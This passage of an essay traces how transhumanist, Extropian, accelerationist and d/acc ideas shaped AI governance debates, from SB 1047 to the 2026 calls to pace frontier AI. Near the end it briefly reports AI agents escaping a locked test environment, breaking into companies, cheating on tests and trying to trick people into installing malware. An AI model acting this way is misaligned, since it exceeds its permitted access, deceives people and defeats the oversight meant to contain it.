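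Yudkowsky and Soares propose an old transhumanist way around this. Both think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather see humanity make itself smarter, for example by uploading, and leave the problem to those smarter people. MIRI hasn't given up on superintelligence, and said in January 2024 that never building it would be an enormous tragedy. But uploading a person still seems decades away, which helps explain why MIRI wants a halt that could last that long. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

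Libertarians object, as More did in January 2026, that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI. Peter Thiel, who helped fund the institute's Singularity Summits, worries that fear of catastrophe will persuade people to accept a world government. In private lectures in 2025, he described a modern Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to inspect data centres and keep track of researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. This is a good answer to a libertarian who expects superintelligence soon, but Max More doubts that today's language models will lead to it. If he is right, the halt would bring the surveillance without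 preventing the extinction or dictatorship that MIRI fears.

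## Accelerationism since 2022

In May 2022, ten months before Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for a worldwide shutdown, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name mocked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had come to spend heavily on the dangers of AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several people replied asking what e/acc was. It lists the investor Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up funder Y Combinator, and Jim O'Neill, who had helped run Peter Thiel's foundation, among those who later adopted the label.

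In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. The investor Lonsdale writes in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* that Verdon had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X and started e/acc to counter the "degrowth and doomer movements". Verdon had also founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware, so he had a financial as well as a philosophical interest in the debate over AI.

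### The argument from physics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022) sets out the theory behind effective accelerationism. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the tendency of some matter to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and giving it off as heat. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy are exponentially more likely. On their account, life evolves because things that copy themselves do this well, and intelligence does it faster by finding patterns that help a living thing get resources. They count capitalism as a form of intelligence because companies and states also compete for resources. They expect the process to end in a "technocapital singularity" and want to help bring it about.

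The physics supports much less than this. The Crooks fluctuation theorem, on which they rely, compares a process with the same process run backwards. In its simplest form,

*P*(forward) ÷ *P*(backward) = exp(*S*),

where *S* is the entropy the process produces, in suitable units. This is why eggs break but don't reassemble. Comparing two different futures, B and C, that start from the same place also requires the probability *R* that each would run backwards:

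*P*(B) ÷ *P*(C) = [*R*(B) ÷ *R*(C)] × exp(*S*(B) − *S*(C)).

Suppose B produces 10 units of entropy and C produces 5. The exponential alone would make B about 148 times as likely as C. But if a high barrier makes the route to B rare in both directions, *R*(B) might be a thousandth of *R*(C), which would make C about seven times as likely as B. Library books would produce more entropy by burning, but they can sit on the shelves for centuries because nothing lights them. So there is no general law that matter goes wherever it can dissipate the most energy.

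Even a correct physical law of this kind wouldn't tell anyone what to do. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes the movement as following the "will of the universe". One reader answered with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. If nobody can stop the acceleration, it doesn't need a movement, and laws against it can't do it much harm. If people can stop it, accelerationists have to give a reason why they shouldn't, other than the direction in which physical systems tend.

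A more charitable reading is that the physics explains which civilisations survive. Those that capture more energy will outcompete the others, so anyone who wants their own to last should help it grow. This is close to what Vinge said about competition. It is at least an argument, because it starts from something people want. But what survives might not be anything they care about. For example, a superhuman AI that killed everyone and covered the galaxy with machinery would capture an enormous amount of energy.

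Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and they expect minds to move into machines in order to reach the stars. They still want a universe with minds in it. They think consciousness appears once an intelligence is large and complex enough, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. A commenter on the forum post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Jezos by saying that he values a world less if it contains less consciousness. That makes the view more humane, but it means he judges futures by how much consciousness they contain rather than by entropy. His optimism then depends on competition favouring conscious machines, and neither he nor bayeslord gives any evidence that it would.

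### Are markets safer than control?

Jezos and bayeslord base their case for markets on Fisher's theorem in population genetics, so it doesn't depend on the thermodynamic argument. In their summary of the theorem, a population's average fitness changes in proportion to how much its members vary in fitness. A regulator who makes everyone do the same thing reduces this variation and so slows adaptation. They add that officials use simple models of a chaotic system, that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top spreads to everything below. In their view, even total surveillance wouldn't fix this, because any model a human can read is too crude to steer an economy.

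Most of this restates Hayek in machine learning terms. It is a decent argument against a ministry that tries to plan the AI industry, but governments can make a narrow rule without understanding the whole system, as they did when they took lead out of petrol without a working model of the economy.

Variation is useful because bad variants fail and good ones spread, but this works only while people survive the failures, as with More's learning by acting. Selection also favours whatever spreads, which in a market means whatever is profitable. The same commenter thought the two camps mainly disagreed about whether markets align technology with human interests on their own, which e/acc assumes and its opponents most want to see demonstrated.

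The warning about corruption at the top is harder to dismiss, since MIRI's draft treaty would give two governments great power over the world's computers. But competition doesn't guarantee that power will stay dispersed. If AI can improve itself quickly, one company might beat its rivals so completely that it holds that power instead.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen helped create the first popular web browser and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the firm's website. In it he relies much more on economics and human welfare than Verdon does. He argues that free markets and technology together make goods ever cheaper, and that more technology can solve any material problem. Thomas's *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* quotes Andreessen's list of the programme's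 enemies, which includes "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle.

Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". Max More had made the same point about ageing in milder language. But by the same reasoning, people who rush a dangerous machine are responsible for the deaths it causes. Comparing the two risks requires estimating how likely each is, and Andreessen gives no estimates.

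In "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023, Andreessen argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He isn't worried about AI because he thinks it will only ever be a tool. Verdon hopes for roughly what Andreessen thinks can't happen, and isn't worried because he thinks AI may be a worthy successor to humanity. They can agree about legislation despite this difference, but their arguments don't strengthen each other because they rest on conflicting premises.

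### How much comes from the Extropians

Kurzweil is the clearest documented link between earlier transhumanism and accelerationism. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists him among its "patron saints", along with Hayek, Jezos and bayeslord, but doesn't list Max More. It also says that accelerationism should fulfil the Law of Accelerating Returns, which is Kurzweil's claim that technological progress feeds on itself.

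Another possible route is through Nick Land, a British philosopher whom both founding texts cite. Land and his colleagues at Warwick University developed the original accelerationism in the 1990s. Evans (2025) calls it a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism, since its proponents wanted technology and capital to speed up until they left humans behind. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't establish that Land got the idea from California. According to *The no-human future* (2026), an essay on Land's philosophy, he saw something much darker in acceleration than the technologists who have taken it up.

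Max More announced an essay on e/acc in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, in November 2024. In his summary, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he says that e/acc has "unacknowledged roots" in extropian transhumanism and in several Singularitarian writers. If e/acc's founders didn't acknowledge those roots, the evidence has to come mostly from similar ideas, which the founders could also have picked up from Hayek, Kurzweil or science fiction. The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, suggests that he knew the word "extropy", but this is weak evidence of influence.

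Some of the similarities between e/acc and the Extropians are quite specific. Jezos and bayeslord were excited about "network states", new communities with different governments that would compete for members, and the Extropians' magazine had published "Privately Produced Law" in 1991. Both groups trust spontaneous order and think restrictions usually do more harm than good. Giulio Prisco, who has called himself an Extropian since the 1990s, noticed the likeness immediately. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023), he writes that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" and covered everything people used to discuss on the Extropian lists, including uploading and space expansion. He found no reason not to adopt the label, although he joked that his own temperament was closer to "slow/acc".

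More and e/acc differ most over who progress is for. When More talks about the harm of delay, he means particular people who will die of ageing. E/acc values the growth of civilisation and intelligence, and treats an individual death as a loss mainly because of what that person would have contributed. More's summary proposes a variant called "long/acc", for longevity, which restores the concern for individuals. He also criticises e/acc's injunction to follow the will of the universe, and says its founders get the contrast with transhumanism wrong. They accuse transhumanists of being "perpetually anchored to the human form", even though transhumanists wanted to upload themselves. He still concludes that e/acc is "more right than wrong".

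More's politics are also more cautious than e/acc's. He told Wood that his approach was to avoid "dangerous and damaging regulation", and the proactionary principle at least lists what a regulator must prove. E/acc's founding post contains no equivalent.

Thomas traces all of this further back, to the futurist FM-2030, who in 1973 proposed replacing left and right with "up" and "down". He thinks e/acc's founders dismiss the risk of extinction because they are repelled by the government intervention it might justify. This is a hostile critic's guess about motives, but it fits the founding post, where the case against central control is much longer than the case that AI will be safe.

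### Thiel's change of view

Thiel is himself a link between the older movement and the newer one. His foundation gave MIRI about $1.6 million, according to MIRI's list of its largest contributors. His suspicion of government is at least as old as most of that support. Thomas quotes Thiel's 2009 claims that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and that there was "a deadly race between politics and technology". Neither view gave him a reason to abandon the Singularity Institute at the time, because it asked almost nothing of governments.

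Peter Thiel had turned against Yudkowsky's circle by January 2023, when he said in a speech at the Oxford Union that it had gone from transhumanist to Luddite. He also attacked a paper by Bostrom that considered worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous inventions. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* appeared two months later, so its demand for a halt can't have been what first put Thiel off. He seems to have objected to the pessimism and to the kind of state that a pessimist might accept. His 2025 lectures on the Antichrist took his worry about such a state much further.

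Thiel isn't an accelerationist of Verdon's sort, though. He has complained for years that technology outside computing has stagnated, and in June 2025 he told the *New York Times* he guessed that AI would be about as big as the internet was in the late 1990s. Someone who expects AI to have an effect of that size will naturally see a world government as a bigger danger than a superintelligence.

### Buterin's d/acc

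In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and had given MIRI several million dollars, replied to Andreessen with *My techno-optimism*. He begins by siding with Andreessen, writing that scepticism about progress has often "gone to dark places" and blaming the 1970s thesis of "limits to growth" for inspiring China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India. But he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it could displace humans as the most capable species, and he puts the chance of catastrophe at around 10%.

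His alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but adds a political condition. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. His examples include clean indoor air, faster vaccines, cryptography and provably secure software. He argues that small free communities can look after themselves where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, but that people need a powerful protector where attack is easy. This gives libertarians who fear Bostrom's singleton a good reason to fund defences now.

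Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised Buterin's essay for combining ideas that people often treat as opposed, such as going faster and maximising safety. Prisco also welcomed it, calling it a "fork" of e/acc. But the clean air and secure software that Buterin favours, like More's defences against germs, may not stop a much more intelligent adversary.

In January 2025 Buterin responded to this problem by accepting some control. He would begin with liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI systems would contain a chip that needs fresh authorisation every week from several international bodies. These bodies could authorise only all the machines or none, so they couldn't favour particular users. This scheme is a much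 improved version of the chip lock in Hibbard's draft law.

| | Extropians | e/acc | Andreessen | d/acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what progress is for | Individuals, who should live longer and more freely | Civilisation and intelligence, in any form | People, through cheaper goods and better lives | People, without new masters |
| What advanced AI will be | Something people can merge with | Possibly a successor | A tool | Possibly a rival; merging is safer |
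| What should restrain it | Liability, contracts and insurance | Competition | Competition and existing law | Defences first, then liability, then an emergency brake |

### The fight over SB 1047

The first big legislative test of these ideas was California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care against "critical harm". That term meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a cyberattack on infrastructure.

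Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, but not on accelerationist grounds. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also said the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

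The opponents of SB 1047 had quite different reasons, and so did the companies that accepted it.

| Who | Position in August 2024 | Commercial stake | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Invests in start-ups, many of which build on free models | It would drive AI companies away and discourage open models |
| Meta | Against | Gave away its models, so couldn't control later uses | It would make open release too risky |
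| OpenAI | Against | The bill would cover its models | Rules for frontier AI should be federal |
| Anthropic | Benefits probably outweigh costs, after amendments | The bill would cover its models | The risks are real and the amended bill is workable |
| Elon Musk | In favour | The bill would probably cover his company xAI | Government should regulate technologies that endanger the public |

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's usual impulses. The philosopher Émile Torres, a severe critic of transhumanism, gives a mixed explanation that seems more plausible. In an interview with Sirius (2023, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*), Torres attributes the race to AGI partly to profit and partly to a bundle of beliefs about a technological utopia, and points out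 that Andreessen has publicly identified himself with that bundle.

In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into Baptists and bootleggers. He borrowed the terms from an economist's account of Prohibition, which Baptists wanted because they thought alcohol was wicked and bootleggers wanted because they sold it illegally. The distinction works just as well for opponents of regulation. More and Prisco are Baptists, since they held much the same opinion for decades when there was hardly any money in it. OpenAI's objection to SB 1047 was a bootlegger's in form, whatever its executives privately believed, because the company objected to this particular law in California and asked for another one. Andreessen himself can't be classified unless a bill forces him to choose between his beliefs and his investments, because both give him reason to take the same side.

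### Overriding the states

Opponents of state laws then turned to Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision on 1 July. Republican leaders tried again late that year through the annual defence bill, but failed.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. The order threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. It also called for draft legislation that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, so its effect depended on the courts,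 Congress and how much states wanted the money.

Meanwhile, a new political fund, Leading the Future, had begun trying to influence Congress. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, including Lonsdale, who had given Verdon a friendly interview on his podcast. The fund said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political funds.

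Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework in place of a patchwork of state laws. A company that sells the same product everywhere has an obvious reason to want that, even if the national rules are fairly demanding. A thoroughgoing accelerationist should find it less attractive, because a single framework is top-down control and removes the kind of variation among state laws that Jezos and bayeslord say a system needs in order to learn. The donors may expect the national rules to be so light that this doesn't matter.

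On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, and David Sacks, the investor whom Trump had put in charge of AI policy, had accused it of using fear to capture regulators. The bootlegger question therefore applies to Anthropic as well, although a company that helps write rules for itself also has to follow them.

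### The White House through October 2026

Accelerationists had good access to the second Trump administration. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he had spent about half his time at Trump's Florida club since the election, and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at his firm, became a White House adviser on AI. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to remove regulations that slow AI down. It also supported research on understanding AI systems and testing them for national security threats, which goes beyond anything in the *Notes*.

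In September 2026, while some heads of AI companies were calling for slower progress, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 29 September he nevertheless signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

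Andreessen had put existential risk on his list of enemies, and the accord treats superintelligence as needing controls, so a committed accelerationist might dislike the accord on principle. A company has much less reason to object, since signing places little burden on it and may help delay a statute.

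## What later AI governance advocacy took from these disputes

The accord that Trump signed in September 2026 has "Super Intelligence" in its title. Around 2000, few people outside the transhumanist mailing lists thought the idea worth a government's time. Transhumanists were partly responsible for the change. People from these circles founded institutes, persuaded donors and wrote papers that later campaigners cited. Other later proposals only resemble transhumanist ones, since people who worry about the same machine can easily think of the same rule independently. Distinguishing influence from coincidence requires documents, such as grant records, lists of participants or citations.

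### From the Extropian list to Oxford

The best-documented link between these disputes and later AI governance advocacy is Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. Its first donor was James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, repeats a story that he spoke to Martin earnestly about existential risk and transhumanism and left him "blown away". The story is hearsay, but it is on record that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for the institute.

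Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the World Transhumanist Association had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits the concept to FHI, but FHI was founded three years later. The idea that later appeared in policy documents therefore came from the movement's own literature.

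Other veterans of the 1990s were also connected to FHI. Anders Sandberg worked there, Robin Hanson was an associate, and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler joined in 2011. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on catastrophic risks. They shared an interest in superhuman AI but had no common policy on it. FHI developed Bostrom's position furthest. He argued that states and developers should coordinate so that technologies arrive in a safer order.

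By the mid-2010s, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had concluded that solving the technical problem of AI safety might not be enough, because someone would still have to make sure developers used the solution. Hibbard had told Yudkowsky much the same in 2003. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recounts that the political scientist Allan Dafoe came to FHI in 2017 to set up an AI governance programme. It became FHI's largest team, left the University of Oxford in 2021 to escape its bureaucracy, and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

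Dafoe's group contributed much that the transhumanists had not. For example, Dafoe and the historian Waqar Zaidi studied the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The group also proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share enormous profits. Hughes had raised the same concern about inequality and wanted to address it with public spending, but this similarity is not evidence that the clause came from him.

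Sandberg lists many contacts with governments. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations, Dafoe addressed a European Parliament subcommittee, and a British prime minister quoted a book by FHI's Toby Ord in a speech to the General Assembly. These contacts show access more than effect. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* makes the stronger claim that the first authoritative international report on AI risks and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both drew on its researchers' work. Both accounts come from insiders, and Sandberg warns that his is not unbiased.

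Money from effective altruists came late to FHI. Martin's school at Oxford gave it about £2.5 million between 2006 and 2014. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism and funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave it two grants in 2017 and 2018, worth £14.9 million in total. FHI left much of the second unspent because the philosophy faculty restricted hiring. By then FHI had worked on existential risk for more than a decade, so the grants explain its size in those years but not its ideas. Sandberg says effective altruists took the idea of existential risk from FHI, while FHI took from them a way of choosing research topics.

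### What the donors kept and what they dropped

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, came to the subject by reading Yudkowsky, whom he met in 2009. He gave money to the Singularity Institute and spoke at its 2012 Summit. That year he also helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In 2014 he and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had written a 2005 paper with Bostrom on how likely a doomsday catastrophe is, were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI has since organised most of the well-known open letters on AI. Its first round of grants, which Elon Musk largely paid for, gave FHI researchers $1.8 million in 2015.

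Tallinn kept Yudkowsky's fear of an AI that its makers can't control, but not his early objection to regulation. In 2021 he led the first large investment in Anthropic, which hoped to make AI safer by building it carefully, and in 2023 he signed the letter asking for a pause in AI development. He has therefore supported both the Singularity Institute's 2001 approach, which was to build AI carefully, and its successor's current one, which is to call for development to stop.

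In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, published a long explanation of why he would not recommend giving to the Singularity Institute. By 2016 he had made AI risk a priority, and he wrote publicly about changing his mind. Luke Muehlhauser, who had directed the institute, joined him in 2015 and later oversaw grants for AI governance. In April 2023 Muehlhauser published a personal list of ideas for American policy, including licences for developing the most advanced models and a system for tracking advanced chips, although the institute had rejected that kind of law in 2001.

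In the acknowledgements of their paper on policy criteria, Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn thank Tallinn, Muehlhauser, Hanson, Nate Soares and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and record a grant from FLI. This is good evidence of contact, but it shows only that these people commented on the paper, not that they shared a position. Hanson and Soares, for example, agree on very little about AI.

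Outsiders have documented the network's spread into government. In a 2024 article on the culture of AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how the network grew through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, and how its members spread into companies, universities and policy organisations. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellowships for AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. A paid adviser can bring an idea to a legislator's attention, but neither account shows that this changed any particular vote.

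### The open letters and the calls to slow down

| Document | What it would have governments do | Who signed | Closest earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Keep in touch with researchers; avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons | AI researchers including Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun, with Bostrom, Kurzweil, Musk and Tallinn | The informal pressure that Yudkowsky preferred in 2001 |
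| Pause letter, March 2023 | Impose a moratorium if companies won't pause for six months; set up regulators, track large computing clusters, establish liability | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Musk and Tallinn | Hughes's regulator, with a temporary halt first |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 people, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | Joy's relinquishment, with conditions for ending it |
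| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research | More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies | Shulman's case for cooperation between states |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Help companies coordinate, then negotiate with authoritarian states | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Bostrom's differential technological development |

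The influence of these disputes is easiest to trace in the Asilomar principles. FLI organised the conference that produced them, and FHI staff took part. The participants agreed that people should plan for "catastrophic or existential risks", which was Bostrom's term, in proportion to their expected impact. They also agreed that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, a problem that Bostrom, Armstrong and Shulman had modelled in their paper on racing. Other principles, on privacy and transparency, belong to ordinary AI ethics. The conference took place where biologists had met in 1975 to agree limits on genetic engineering. The principles were not binding, so people who disagreed about regulation could all sign them, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018.

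By 2023 FLI wanted governments to act. Its pause letter clearly drew on the earlier debates, since it quoted the Asilomar principles and cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in its notes. More would probably have welcomed only one of the new demands on governments, liability. The 2025 statement is much shorter and stricter, and its condition of public support would give ordinary people a veto. Hibbard had wanted something similar, over Yudkowsky's objections. The statement's signatories also included too many politicians, religious figures and celebrities for it to be called a transhumanist document.

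The employees' letter of 28 July 2026 was more modest. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted the American government to help develop the technical and political means to slow down, in case this became necessary. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

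The letter's signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research. I. J. Good had described that mechanism in 1965, and the Singularity Institute had based its politics on it. The letter's policy has a more recent precedent in GovAI's *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposed that AI developers pause based on tests for dangerous capabilities. Earlier calls for a moratorium had not linked a pause to such tests. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the idea was already respectable among specialists three years before the letter.

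In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve, though he added that "Progress will still seem fast". His reasons were that AI was beginning to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

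Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The second step needs government help because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. He also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States. This is very close to differential technological development, including Bostrom's preference for "responsible" countries.

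There is evidence that Amodei knew this literature. Sandberg lists him as a co-author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that grew out of an FHI workshop. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper he co-wrote, also cites Bostrom, but mainly to say that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. Amodei had therefore certainly encountered Bostrom's ideas, but it is unclear whether pacing came from them.

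Sam Altman and Elon Musk gave Amodei qualified support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would do little to address Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Donald Trump's answer that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese newspaper's complaint that Amodei wanted to preserve an American monopoly.

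In November, Amodei (2026) followed up with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei meant them as a minimum and opposed a broad federal override of state laws, which puts him against the accelerationist lobby. Thezvi also complains that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. McGinnis's 2010 plan to fund safe AI had a similar weakness.

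### One ideology or several?

In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle", which treats most of these movements as one ideology. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe), rationalism (the community around Yudkowsky's writing), effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that this ideology explains why companies want to build AGI and why the people building it can present themselves as the ones to make it safe, while existing systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

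Gebru had clashed with FLI a year earlier, when the pause letter cited a paper she had co-written on the dangers of language models. She and her co-authors replied that the letter distracted people from present harms with imaginary "powerful digital minds", and they blamed longtermism. They too wanted regulation, but with rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs.

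The best evidence for the label is that the same circles helped to create the companies, so some of the people now trying to slow the AI race helped to start it. In the interview with Sirius, Torres points out that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had received money from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute and had spoken at its Summits. Hassabis, another co-founder, gave a talk at an FHI conference in 2011.

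Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, makes the most detailed case that these ideas entered policy under another name, calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, Hughes advised the transhumanist movement in 2002 to drop its libertarian image and stress safety, and Bostrom and his followers learned to warn of a technology's dangers while continuing to promote it. She calls this strategy inoculation, because admitting the risks in advance protects the project from its critics. She also argues that the strategy diverts officials' limited attention from present problems to speculative ones.

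Gleiberman is right about the long-term goal. Bostrom said that it would be a huge tragedy if people never developed machine intelligence, and MIRI still says something similar. Her account of method is weaker, because she shows that Hughes recommended a change of image but not that Bostrom or the founders of effective altruism took his advice. Torres considers Hughes a minor influence compared with Bostrom. Gleiberman also wrote that effective altruists thought it wrong-headed to halt the development of superintelligence, but her paper appeared in April 2023, days after Yudkowsky had called on governments to halt it, even by bombing data centres. His proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was trying to bring in the technology covertly.

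The more general reply is that the label hides the disagreement that matters most for law. It covers More, who wants no AI regulator; Hughes, who wanted a global one; Yudkowsky, who wants an international halt; and Andreessen, who opposes nearly all such measures. Knowing that the label applies to someone is therefore almost no help in predicting how they would vote on a bill. Torres accepts that transhumanists vary politically and says that the label is meant to capture the techno-utopian vision and its worst aspects, which Torres thinks have become the most influential. That is a reasonable way to use the label, but it makes it a theory of why people care about AGI and a poor guide to what they want done.

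People can take existential risk seriously without fearing that AI will cause human extinction. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, defends transhumanism and the study of existential risk against the science writer Adam Becker. He also co-edited the book that included Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. Yet he calls the fear that advanced AI will exterminate people "unsupported nonsense" and agrees with Hanson that future AIs will be humanity's descendants.

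Bell and Taillandier offer a better description of transhumanism, as a constellation of views that rework older political traditions and share some themes. One theme is vanguardism, which gives scientific or economic elites a special role in deciding humanity's priorities. That theme survives in AI governance, where company employees, expert evaluators and a few chief executives made the main proposals of 2026. It is weaker in the 2025 statement, which gives the public a say.

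Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of AGI. Soares also wants governments to stop general-purpose training and let narrower work continue. His reasons are quite different from theirs, but MIRI is closer to Gebru and Torres than to More on what a company should be free to build.

### Other reasons for the same demands

Recent events explain the timing of the 2026 proposals much better than old essays do. The employees' letter came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach rattled even Altman, whom it describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, and that he then said the industry might have to pace AI development. He also said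 the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The breach helps explain why he returned to the idea of a speed limit in 2026, but he had already raised it in May 2023, when he and two colleagues suggested an agreement to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year.

Legislators now cite incidents too. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) mentions agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. But the California and New York legislatures had passed their laws in 2025, so these incidents can explain only the sponsors' new urgency, not why the laws passed.

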